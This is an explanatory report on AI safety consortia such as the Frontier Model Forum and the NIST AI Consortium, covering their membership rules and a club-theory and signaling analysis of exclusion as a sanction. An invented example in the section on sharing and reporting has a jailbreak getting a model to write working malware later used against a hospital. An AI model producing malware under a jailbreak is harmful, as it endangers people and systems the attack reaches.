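# Membership and exclusion in AI safety consortia as pressure and signal

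## What is an AI safety consortium, and what does a member get?

An AI safety consortium is a standing group of organisations, with a membership list, that work together on the safety or security of artificial intelligence. Most members are companies that build or use AI systems, though some consortia also admit universities, charities and public agencies. For example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the companies that build them compete directly with each other.

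The Frontier Model Forum lists three tasks on its *Our mission* page: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society exchange information. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives. Its operating revenue was a modest $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), or about $500,000 for each of the six members if they paid equal shares. Whether a threat of exclusion could change a company's conduct depends largely on what members get for that money and what companies outside go without.

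### Terms

Some of what a consortium produces is a club good, a benefit that many can use at once but that the group can keep from non-members. One example is the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange of warnings about AI threats. Only member firms take part, according to the forum's March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A company that shares a warning still has the knowledge itself, so adding a recipient takes almost no extra effort, but a developer outside the exchange never sees the message. By contrast, a safety guide on a public website is what economists call a public good, because anyone can read it.

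Free-riding means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it. A developer free-rides if it reads every warning its rivals post and posts none of its own. Closing the exchange to outsiders stops them from free-riding, but a member can still read warnings without posting any.

A company can be outside a consortium by the consortium's decision or by its own. Exclusion is a consortium's decision to refuse, suspend or expel an organisation, as the FMF would do if it turned away a developer that had published no safety guidelines. Abstention is an organisation's decision not to join a consortium that it could join. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* describes an apparent case, in which Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were all missing from the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, when IBM and Meta launched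 it in 2023. Exit is a member's decision to leave, announced or not, as a company would do if it quietly stopped paying its FMF fees and withdrew. A membership list shows only current members, so readers cannot use it to tell these cases apart. ITPro could only guess why companies were missing from the AI Alliance, suggesting that four of them already had the FMF.

A signal is an act from which outsiders can learn something about a company, because a worse company would lose too much by copying it. Letting independent testers examine a model before release and publish whatever they find could be a signal, if a developer with a dangerous model would lose too much by doing the same. Joining a consortium is a signal only if it meets that condition, and many announcements of new members do not clearly meet it.

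A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a company for breaking a rule or norm, ranging from private criticism to expulsion. For example, fellow members might stop sharing threat warnings with a company that had misused a rival's disclosure. Exclusion can be a sanction, but a body that refuses a small firm because the firm builds no frontier models is not punishing it.

### Five types of body

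The value of a membership depends a good deal on who else can join. The existing bodies fall into five types based on who is eligible. In the table, NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, and an ISAC is an information sharing and analysis center, a member body through which one industry exchanges reports of cyber threats.

| Type | Body | Founded | Who may join | What members receive |
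|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer club | Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that meet safety criteria | Private threat information, a seat on the board, joint work on good practice |
| Partnership with civil society | Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, non-profits and academic institutions | A place in joint discussions and in drafting guidance |
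| Open-enrolment alliance | AI Alliance | 2023 | Companies, universities and open-source foundations | Joint projects on evaluation standards, safety tools and training |
| Open-enrolment alliance | Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | Industry, researchers and government partners | A part in building open security tools and shaping shared standards |
| Government-convened consortium | US AI Safety Institute Consortium, now the NIST AI Consortium | 2024 | Organisations that NIST accepts | A part in the agency's work on AI testing and guidelines |
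| Information-sharing centre | ISACs | Varies by industry | Organisations in the industry concerned | Reports of cyber threats from other members |

The sharpest contrast is between the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and the open alliances. According to its *Membership* page, the FMF asks applicants for evidence of capability, a safety record and willingness to contribute. The Open Secure AI Alliance's page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has an enrolment link, and the alliance's stated aim is to turn members' discoveries into protections that everyone can use. If it succeeds, a company that never enrols will have the same tools as one that did. Members gain influence over what the group builds, and perhaps some credit for building it, but the arrangement is not much of a club good.

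Companies also join several bodies at once. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists the founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, which develops open-source security guidance under OASIS, a standards non-profit. They include five of the FMF's six members, all but Meta. A consortium can also be a member of another, as when the FMF joined the US government's consortium in February 2024. A company may therefore be absent from one list simply because it is busy with other commitments.

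A sixth type may be emerging. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month, Stan (2026) relayed reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would write standards for how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. The most important detail for sanctions is what the body could do to a company that broke its rules, and the companies had not settled this, or at least had not disclosed it.

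### What membership supplies

Members can get private information, a say in standards, access to officials, legal cover and reputation, though outsiders can get some version of most of these.

Private information is the hardest benefit to replace. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) share details of flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They also share details of threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and of "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. By February 2026, according to the FMF's *Progress Update*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols with one another. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which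 a recipient may use such material, all related to safety and security. That restriction matters to a company deciding whether to admit a weakness to its competitors.

The FMF reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no count of exchanges and no example of a specific fix in either document. Because the material is confidential, outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is, and a company considering membership has to take it partly on trust.

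Outsiders get a distilled version of what members share with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, all free to read. They cover subjects such as security practices for AI agents and the thresholds at which a model's biological knowledge calls for stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those that a company should keep to itself.

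Some sensitive material also reaches non-members. The biosecurity group SecureBio, a grantee of the AI Safety Fund that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) now manages, built a test of 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses. The FMF reports that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the test whether or not they have any tie to a member. The FMF also plans to try voluntary exchanges with frontier developers that are not members. If these exchanges work, they would be good for safety, but they would leave the FMF with less to withhold from non-members.

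Non-members can also influence standards, though usually at a later stage. FMF members work on shared practices in standing groups, and the biology group has invited outside experts to its meetings every two months, so a specialist can attend even if their employer is not a member. In November 2026 the FMF proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the CVSS scores that security staff use to rank software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the system considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Any developer can adopt such a scale once it is public, but a member can argue about the criteria while they are still in draft, and a company whose products would score badly has an obvious reason to want that chance. Governments ask for comments publicly. The FMF has sent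 five responses to such requests in the US, and non-members can respond too. The Open Secure AI Alliance takes comments on its drafts through a public web page.

Large developers do not need a consortium to reach officials. The US government made model-testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to give the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI Join US Government AI Model Testing*. xAI was not an FMF member. In June, the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that many frontier developers already have such two-way channels of their own (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A small company with no model that officials are eager to test is in a weaker position, so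 a seat in a government-convened consortium could be worth more to it.

Membership offers limited legal cover. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and lawyers worry when rivals exchange confidential material. The FMF has built legal and technical arrangements meant to keep its exchanges within that law and to protect members' intellectual property. These save each pair of members from negotiating its own terms, though two companies outside the FMF could in principle still do so. The arrangements don't give members immunity. In the same testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that membership hadn't settled the question.

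The remaining benefit of membership is reputation. When Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, the Forum announced that its members "share a desire to get it right on safety", which credited both newcomers with that desire. A company outside the group can build its own reputation by publishing its safety rules and test results, but it cannot benefit from the group's. The benefit depends on how selective the group is, so joining an alliance that enrols any organisation willing to sign up does little for a member's reputation.

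### Sharing, reporting and response

Consortia often promise to help when something goes wrong with an AI system. The FMF's May 2026 brief distinguishes three things this promise can mean, which people tend to confuse.

An invented case shows how information sharing, incident reporting and incident response differ. A developer discovers that a jailbreak gets its model to write working malware, and that a criminal has already used the malware against a hospital. If the developer describes the jailbreak to its competitors so that they can test their own models, that is information sharing, a continuing and usually voluntary exchange in which every participant both gives and receives information to prevent the next attack. If the law requires the developer to notify a regulator of the attack within a set number of days, the notice is incident reporting, a one-way report that is triggered by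 a defined event and keeps an authority informed. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers block the jailbreak, its security staff close the criminal's account, and outside investigators work out how the attack happened. This work of containing the harm and recovering from it is incident response, which the affected company mostly leads itself, under time pressure.

Voluntary sharing, mandatory reporting and incident response can interfere with one another. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less with fellow members if a message could trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that a very broad definition of "incident" would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels. A duty to report also doesn't give anyone the staff or plans to respond. These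 are reasonable points, and aviation and nuclear power have faced similar problems. But the FMF is not neutral, because its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and they would benefit from narrow definitions and long deadlines.

The FMF does only some of this work. It runs an information-sharing arrangement, and members may use what they learn there to improve their response plans in advance. It is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to its slides for a NIST workshop two days after the brief came out. So even good evidence that FMF members share jailbreaks with each other does not show that a regulator would hear about the hospital, or that any other member would help with the clean-up.

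The Open Secure AI Alliance has drafted a plan that does not fit neatly into these terms. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, promptly inform the parties affected and turn recurring failures into safeguards for general use. A company writing to SAFE would be reporting an incident in the ordinary sense, because it would be telling a designated body that something had gone wrong. But that body would be private, and it would pass what it learned on to other companies, as in information sharing.

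## How do these bodies decide who may join?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is selective about its members, while the US government's NIST AI Consortium takes almost any organisation with something technical to contribute. Strict entry rules could make organisations value membership and fear losing it, but only if the body applies the rules it publishes, and outsiders can check this for only some of the rules.

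### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

On its membership page, the Frontier Model Forum lists five requirements, covering capability, documentation, safety reviews, outside research and contribution.

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale. A cloud company that runs other developers' models for its customers could therefore qualify without having built one. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. If the best year-old model scores 60 on some set of tests and today's leader scores 90, a developer whose model scores 65 has a frontier model by this definition, even though it is well behind the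 leader. Faster progress makes the definition easier to meet because it widens the gap between year-old models and the leader.

The FMF chose this broad definition to bring in more companies that could contribute. Its original rule, in the 2023 launch text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, was narrower. A frontier model had to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and members had to both develop and deploy such models. Read literally, that rule would have excluded nearly every company except the one whose model had most recently surpassed all others.

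The documentation requirement is the easiest to check. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. All six members have done something of this kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A frontier AI framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

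But non-members have published safety frameworks too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six are the FMF's members, and the others are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. The documentation requirement also probably does little to screen out weak guidelines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides, and four of those five companies belong to the FMF.

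Members must also give evidence that they assess each model's safety throughout its lifetime, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Because the wording is "may", a company that has never held back a model can meet this requirement, as long as its procedures allow for doing so. A list of the releases each applicant had delayed, with the reasons, would be much more informative, but the FMF does not publish one. The evidence goes to the FMF, and the public sees whatever the company chooses to release.

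The requirement on research and evaluation is similarly loose. Members must support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society. The FMF sets no minimum amount on its membership page, names no acceptable evaluators and doesn't require that evaluators be free to publish. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to sign up for US government review of its models, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs. Meta was an FMF member at the time, while xAI, which had agreed to government testing the month before, was not. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because Meta could have met the FMF's requirement by using other evaluators, but an outsider couldn't have told from the membership list which of the two companies had signed.

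Finally, a member must take part in the Frontier Model Forum's workshops and activities and fund its work for at least three years. The Forum does not publish its fees, but its revenue rose by $1 million between the 2024 and 2025 financial years as membership grew from four companies to six. That would fit a flat fee of about $500,000, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. The three-year term probably matters more, because it discourages companies from joining for the announcement and leaving soon after. If the term runs from the date of joining, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027, while the four founders have been free to stop paying since July 2026.

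### Who makes the decision

The FMF's board consists of one representative from each member company, so an applicant is asking to join a body that its competitors oversee. Of the six representatives listed in the 2024-2025 annual report, four had jobs in policy or public affairs. The others were Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services.

A company that wants to join the FMF writes to an email address. Neither the membership page nor the annual report explains who votes on an application, what majority is required, how long a decision takes, or whether a rejected company receives reasons or can appeal. The FMF announces new members but has not published a list of applicants or refusals. It phrases its criteria as continuing duties ("Member firms must") but has not published a timetable for checking whether existing members still meet them.

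There is a reasonable case for some discretion. No formula can define a "track record of safety", and a company will share records of its internal reviews more readily if it knows they will stay private. Precise rules would also be easier to satisfy on paper. But outsiders can't tell whether two applicants with similar records were treated the same, and the people judging them have commercial interests at stake. A board might want to deny a rival the FMF's threat warnings and the credit that comes with membership. It might also want the rival inside, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and because a new member shares the costs. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can use admission rules to shut a rival out.

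### From four members to six

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The FMF's list of announcements shows no other members joining or leaving up to the summer of 2026. On 4 June 2026, its executive director named the same six companies to a House subcommittee, in testimony that the FMF published online (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

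In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released its scale for rating jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included supportive statements from executives at Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta, which raised some doubt about whether Meta was still a member. Meta may have left, but it may also have stayed and played no part in this project, or its press office may not have approved a quotation in time. Anthropic credited security experts "across member companies" without naming the companies, so its statement doesn't show whether Meta was still one of them. The lack of a quotation from Meta is weak evidence that it left, and the six companies named in June remain the best-supported list of members.

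The FMF has admitted two companies since its launch. This could mean that few companies qualified, that few applied, or that the FMF turned some away, and its published records don't show which.

### xAI against the criteria

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a useful test of how much an outsider can work out. It builds large general-purpose models, it has published a safety framework, and it was on neither the FMF's 2025 roster nor the June 2026 one.

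In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) named the FMF's best practices, such as "red-teaming protocols" (procedures for deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), among the standards it consults. The current version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, still refers to standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization but no longer mentions the FMF (xAI, 2026). Neither the citation nor its removal is strong evidence about any relationship between xAI and the FMF, because anyone can cite the FMF's public guidance, and dropping the citation need not mean that a relationship ended.

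xAI made other changes that bear more directly on the criteria. In December it set numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The June version has thresholds and risk tiers for accepting risk but gives no numbers for them, and xAI removed the section on public transparency and third-party review. xAI also added a firmer commitment, to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

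| FMF criterion | What xAI has made public | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Grok, which the public can use | Yes, by testing Grok against the best year-old models |
| Acknowledgement of risks, with published guidelines | Frameworks covering mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with harmful manipulation added in June 2026 | Yes, though not whether xAI follows them |
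| Reviews that may delay or suspend deployment | A commitment to evaluate models before public release and to proceed only if risks are acceptable | Only that xAI has made the commitment |
| Support for outside research and evaluation | Outside cyber assessments, work with biosecurity experts, and a government testing agreement | Partly. The agreement is public, but the depth of the testing is unclear |
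| Participation and three years of funding | Nothing in either framework | No |

xAI has a good claim to meet the criteria in the first two rows. It has the documentation, and anyone can check its capability by running the comparison. However, xAI wrote the December framework to comply with a California law on frontier AI and took much of the June version's terminology from the EU's code of practice. A framework written with regulators in mind gives the FMF weaker evidence of a company's own commitment to safety than one written without regard to any law.

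The review criterion is harder to assess. In December, xAI reserved the option to release a model despite a bad benchmark result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Its example was a model with dangerous cyber skills that it might give to trusted defenders. This exception could be sensible, or it could become a way to approve almost any release. The FMF could ask to see how xAI had made past release decisions, but outsiders have only the policy to judge by.

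xAI's record on outside evaluation is mixed. It reported in December that independent assessors had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks. It also said that it had identified the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons with experts at SecureBio, NIST and the research organisations RAND and EBRC. Since then its commitments to government have grown while its published framework has become less specific. Its May 2026 testing agreement helped to bring the number of major firms in the US government's programme to five, by the count of AI Law Wiki (2026). In September it signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A promise of an audit is weaker evidence than an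 audit. Neither framework describes any support for independent studies of AI's effects on society, which the FMF also expects.

None of this shows why xAI is not a member. It may never have applied, it may have been rejected, or it and the FMF may have disagreed about terms. Neither framework mentions an application, and nor do the FMF's announcements. Without evidence from xAI or the FMF, there is no basis for concluding that the FMF rejected xAI or that xAI refused to join.

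### The NIST consortium

xAI does belong to the government's consortium, where it appears under the name SpaceXAI. Getting in is much simpler than at the FMF. An organisation sends NIST a letter of interest stating what role it would play, what expertise it has, and what products, data or other technical resources it would bring. NIST estimates that filling in the form takes about five minutes. NIST then screens the applicant and, if satisfied, offers it a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a contract under which a federal laboratory works on research with an outside party.

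According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any legal entity with something to contribute may apply, including one outside the United States, but individuals may not. NIST does not ask for a published safety policy, a process for delaying releases or a record of outside testing. It selects organisations on a first-come, first-served basis once they have sent complete letters, a rule it has kept since it announced the consortium in the Federal Register (2023).

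NIST has some discretion over who joins. It screens applicants by "internal processes and procedures" that it does not describe, and it can decline them. At one stage it had stopped taking new letters, so an organisation might have been missing from the list only because it asked too late. NIST now accepts letters continuously and expects to review them about twice a year. The main difference from the FMF is that a government agency makes the decision, and the agency doesn't compete with the applicants.

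The consortium's purpose has changed since its first members joined. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. It now focuses on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of American AI. Some safety work remains, such as a task group on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of a broader move away from "safety" under President Trump, whose administration had already renamed the AI Safety Institute.

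Existing members did not have to reapply. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) told them that they "may be asked" to sign amendments to their agreements, but in its press release it made signing a requirement. An organisation that had joined to work on AI safety therefore had to accept a different purpose to stay.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the application page had also been reworded to invite organisations to help develop a measurement science for "super intelligence". This doesn't mean that NIST now wants only companies that are trying to build superhuman AI.

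The membership lists changed considerably over the same period. According to NIST, the consortium started with about 200 members and had brought together more than 280 by May 2026. The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has only about 190 entries. Many names on NIST's inaugural list from February 2024 are missing from it, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Databricks, Stability AI, Stanford's AI centres, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Newcomers since 2024 include xAI, Oracle, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and the Future of Life Institute. The FMF and all six of its members are on both lists.

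Some of the dozens of organisations missing from the list may have left because NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, but slow paperwork could account for many of the absences. At the end of July, NIST was still telling members what to do if their amendment hadn't arrived, misspelled their name or listed the wrong researcher. Other organisations may have left well before the renaming, or lost interest. The pattern also doesn't fit a simple political explanation very well. Several civil society groups disappeared, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI stayed on the list, and Black in AI was added. A protest is hard to identify without an explanation from at least a few of the missing organisations.

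NIST also restricts what members can say about their membership. Under the amended agreement, a member may use one set paragraph, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they need NIST's clearance to publish an opinion piece about the consortium. These rules make it harder for a company to present membership, which requires only a short application, as a government endorsement. They may also make it harder for members to criticise the consortium. Outsiders have little other information about it, since the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop.

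### Paid tiers, open enrolment and a possible new gate

Other bodies have different entry requirements. A charity that has never trained a model can take part in the Partnership on AI, although it would not meet the FMF's capability test. The Coalition for Secure AI offers paid tiers of membership, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, has open enrolment. Easy entry suits groups that write shared software or guidance, because they benefit from many contributors and have little reason to keep anyone out.

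The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could work quite differently. According to Stan, the three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they chose a purely private body after a plan for one with federal oversight stalled. Its membership rules were still undecided in late September 2026, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The body would set benchmarks for deciding which models were capable enough to need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they crossed the threshold.

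Such a body would need to decide both whose models it assesses and who helps write the rules, which the FMF can treat as a single question. If it assessed a company's models without giving that company a say in the rules, the company could come under pressure to meet standards written by its competitors. 李 reported that some people in the industry already worry about this, especially on behalf of open-source developers.

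## Why would the threat of exclusion change what a company does?

A company can join a consortium, enjoy the benefits and quietly ignore the rules. The threat of exclusion discourages this only if the company has enough to lose and the consortium is likely enough to expel it. This theory comes mainly from economists' work on shared facilities, environmental programmes and hiring.

### What a member has to lose

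The economist James Buchanan set out a theory of clubs in 1965, using a swimming pool as his example. The members share the cost of the pool, so each newcomer lowers the others' share but adds to the crowding. For any one member, the club is the right size when the saving from one more newcomer equals the loss from extra crowding. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, quotes Buchanan calling this a theory of "optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". People are reluctant to share the cost if they expect others to swim for free, so the club must be able to keep out anyone who doesn't pay.

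Buchanan expected cooperation to be easier in small groups, where members adapt to what the others do. In a large group, each person assumes that their behaviour won't affect anyone else's, and so free-rides. By that reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), with six members, should find it easier to cooperate than the NIST consortium, with about 190. Unlike the swimming pool in Buchanan's example, a threat warning doesn't get crowded when more members use it. But each extra FMF member is one more company that could leak a secret or embarrass the others with a scandal.

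In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) applied Buchanan's idea to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to do more than the law requires. Members may pay a small fee, but keeping the promise costs them more. In return they can use the programme's name, which is a club good because only members can claim it. Some companies will be tempted to use the name without keeping the promise. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as defences against this.

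### When keeping the rule pays

Suppose that membership is worth b to a company and that keeping a rule costs it c. If the company keeps the rule, it ends up with b − c. If it breaks the rule it saves c, but there is a probability p that the consortium finds out and expels it. It then loses b and also pays S, which stands for any penalty that outsiders add, such as cancelled contracts. On average, breaking the rule leaves the company with (1 − p)b − pS. Keeping the rule is at least as good if

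p(b + S) ≥ c

Suppose the chance of detection is p = 0.5, membership is worth b = 10, and keeping the rule costs c = 6, in any unit of money. The company is left with 4 if it keeps the rule and 5 on average if it breaks it, so it breaks the rule. In the formula, 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6. If outsiders add a penalty of S = 4 when the company is caught, breaking the rule leaves it with only 3 on average, so it keeps the rule. The formula now gives 0.5 × 14 = 7, which is more than 6. The consortium could get the same result without outside help by raising the chance of detection to at least 0.6 or making membership worth at least 12.

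A consortium cannot use expulsion alone to enforce a rule that costs a company more than membership is worth, however well it detects violations, because the company would do better to leave. This matters for the FMF because a big developer can read its publications and reach officials without joining, so membership is worth only what it adds beyond that. Members evidently think this is worth at least the fee, but holding back a major model for a few months could cost far more. The threat of expulsion might therefore be enough to make a member publish a safety framework or attend workshops, but much too weak to make it delay a product.

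The probability p is also lower than it may seem, because someone has to notice the breach and then the other members have to agree to expel the company. If half of all breaches are noticed and half of those lead to expulsion, p is 0.25. Even with the outside penalty, the expected loss is then 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, which is again too little to deter the company from breaking the rule. The FMF has published no timetable for rechecking its members, which makes p hard to estimate from outside.

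Outside penalties can make up for a weak club. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that US nuclear operators can buy cover from their industry's mutual insurer only if they belong to the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so S is large. Trout argues that AI developers likewise share one reputation, and that a disaster at one careless company could devastate them all. That gives them a reason to police each other, though each would prefer its competitors to do the work. He thinks the FMF is still very far from resembling the nuclear body.

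### What membership can tell outsiders

Expulsion hurts a company more if outsiders treat membership as a sign of safety. Whether they should depends on which companies find it worthwhile to join. Spence (1973) studied a similar problem in hiring in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer, and a second group, twice as productive, is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y\* and 1 to everyone else.

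The less productive workers stay uneducated if 1 is more than 2 − y\*, so y\* must be above 1. The more productive workers get the education if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. Any y\* between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

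Likewise, membership in a consortium separates safe companies from unsafe ones only if its value outweighs the burden of joining for a safe company but not for an unsafe one. Suppose membership is worth 5 to either kind.

| Entry condition | Cost to safe company | Cost to unsafe company | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Flat fee of 6 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| Fee of 1 plus enforced safety tests | 2 | 8 | Only the safe company |

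A safety requirement can separate the two companies. A flat fee can't, because membership is worth 4 to each of them, so any fee low enough to attract one also attracts the other. The safe company already runs most of the required tests and would spend only 1 more to pass them, so it gains 3 by joining. The unsafe company would have to spend 7 more, so it would lose 3 by joining and stays out.

If membership became worth 9, both companies would join, and outsiders could no longer tell from membership which had been safer to begin with. But the unsafe company would now be running the tests, which may matter more to the public. Potoski and Prakash similarly argue that an environmental programme that attracts laggards and improves them may achieve more than one that attracts only companies with good records.

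The requirement works only if the consortium enforces it. Instead of spending 7 on tests, the unsafe company could pay the fee of 1 and pretend to comply. If it has a one-in-two chance of expulsion, it keeps the benefit of 5 half the time and comes out 1.5 ahead on average. So it joins, and outsiders learn no more from its membership than they would if the consortium charged only a flat fee. An outside penalty of 4 on expelled companies would turn that gain into a loss of 0.5, so the company would stay out. Without such a penalty, an unsafe company may want to join even more than a safe one does, because it needs a good reputation more. Economists use the term adverse selection for this tendency of weakly enforced programmes to attract the companies with the most to hide.

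According to Potoski and Prakash, strict rules make a programme's name more valuable but put off companies that expect too little reward, while a programme that everyone joins does little to identify the leaders. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in another paper called *Green Clubs*, modelled a related tension between the crowding that Buchanan described and free-riding on the environmental benefits that other companies produce.

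A signal can also hurt those who don't send it. If half of Spence's workers are more productive and half are less, and employers can't tell them apart, everyone earns 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive earn 1. The more productive earn 2, but their education costs them more than 0.5, so they are worse off too. Similarly, once outsiders treat membership as a sign of safety, they will think less of companies that stay out, including safe ones that abstained for unrelated reasons. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors and others may punish absence without rewarding membership at all. Companies then join mainly to avoid standing out.

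### What expulsion costs everyone else

Members also lose something when they expel a company, particularly if the consortium exists to share information. Suppose five developers each see a different fifth of all AI incidents. Out of 100 incidents, each developer sees 20 and learns of the other 80 from the rest. If four of them expel the fifth, each remaining member knows of 80 incidents and the expelled developer knows of only 20.

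The outsider has lost 80 reports, four times as many as any one member, but the four members together have also lost 80. The two totals match for any number of equal companies, because every report the outsider stops receiving corresponds to one it stops sending. A company that knows this may doubt that its fellow members would carry out the threat.

The least careful company may also have the most to report. If it tests its models less thoroughly, more of them will fail in public, and criminals may try new methods on it first because its safeguards are the easiest to beat. Suppose it sees 40 of the 100 incidents and the other four members see 15 each. If it is expelled, each remaining member loses 40 reports, or 160 in total, while the expelled company loses 60. Some of the reports the members lose would have described attacks that criminals were about to try on their own models. The careless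 company also stops receiving warnings, which makes its users less safe.

This argument depends on the careless company reporting what it sees. A company that is lax about testing may also fail to notice incidents, or may hide them. If it had been passing on only 5 of its 40 incidents, each member would lose very little by expelling it. The loss is also smaller if incidents overlap, since members would find some of the same flaws themselves.

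A consortium could keep the reports by imposing a milder sanction, such as taking away a company's board seat and its right to advertise its membership but leaving it in the threat exchange. This would be a weaker deterrent. If information makes up 6 of the 10 that membership is worth, the company has only 4 left to lose. With the outside penalty of 4 and a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected loss is 4, so it is no longer worth following a rule that costs 6.

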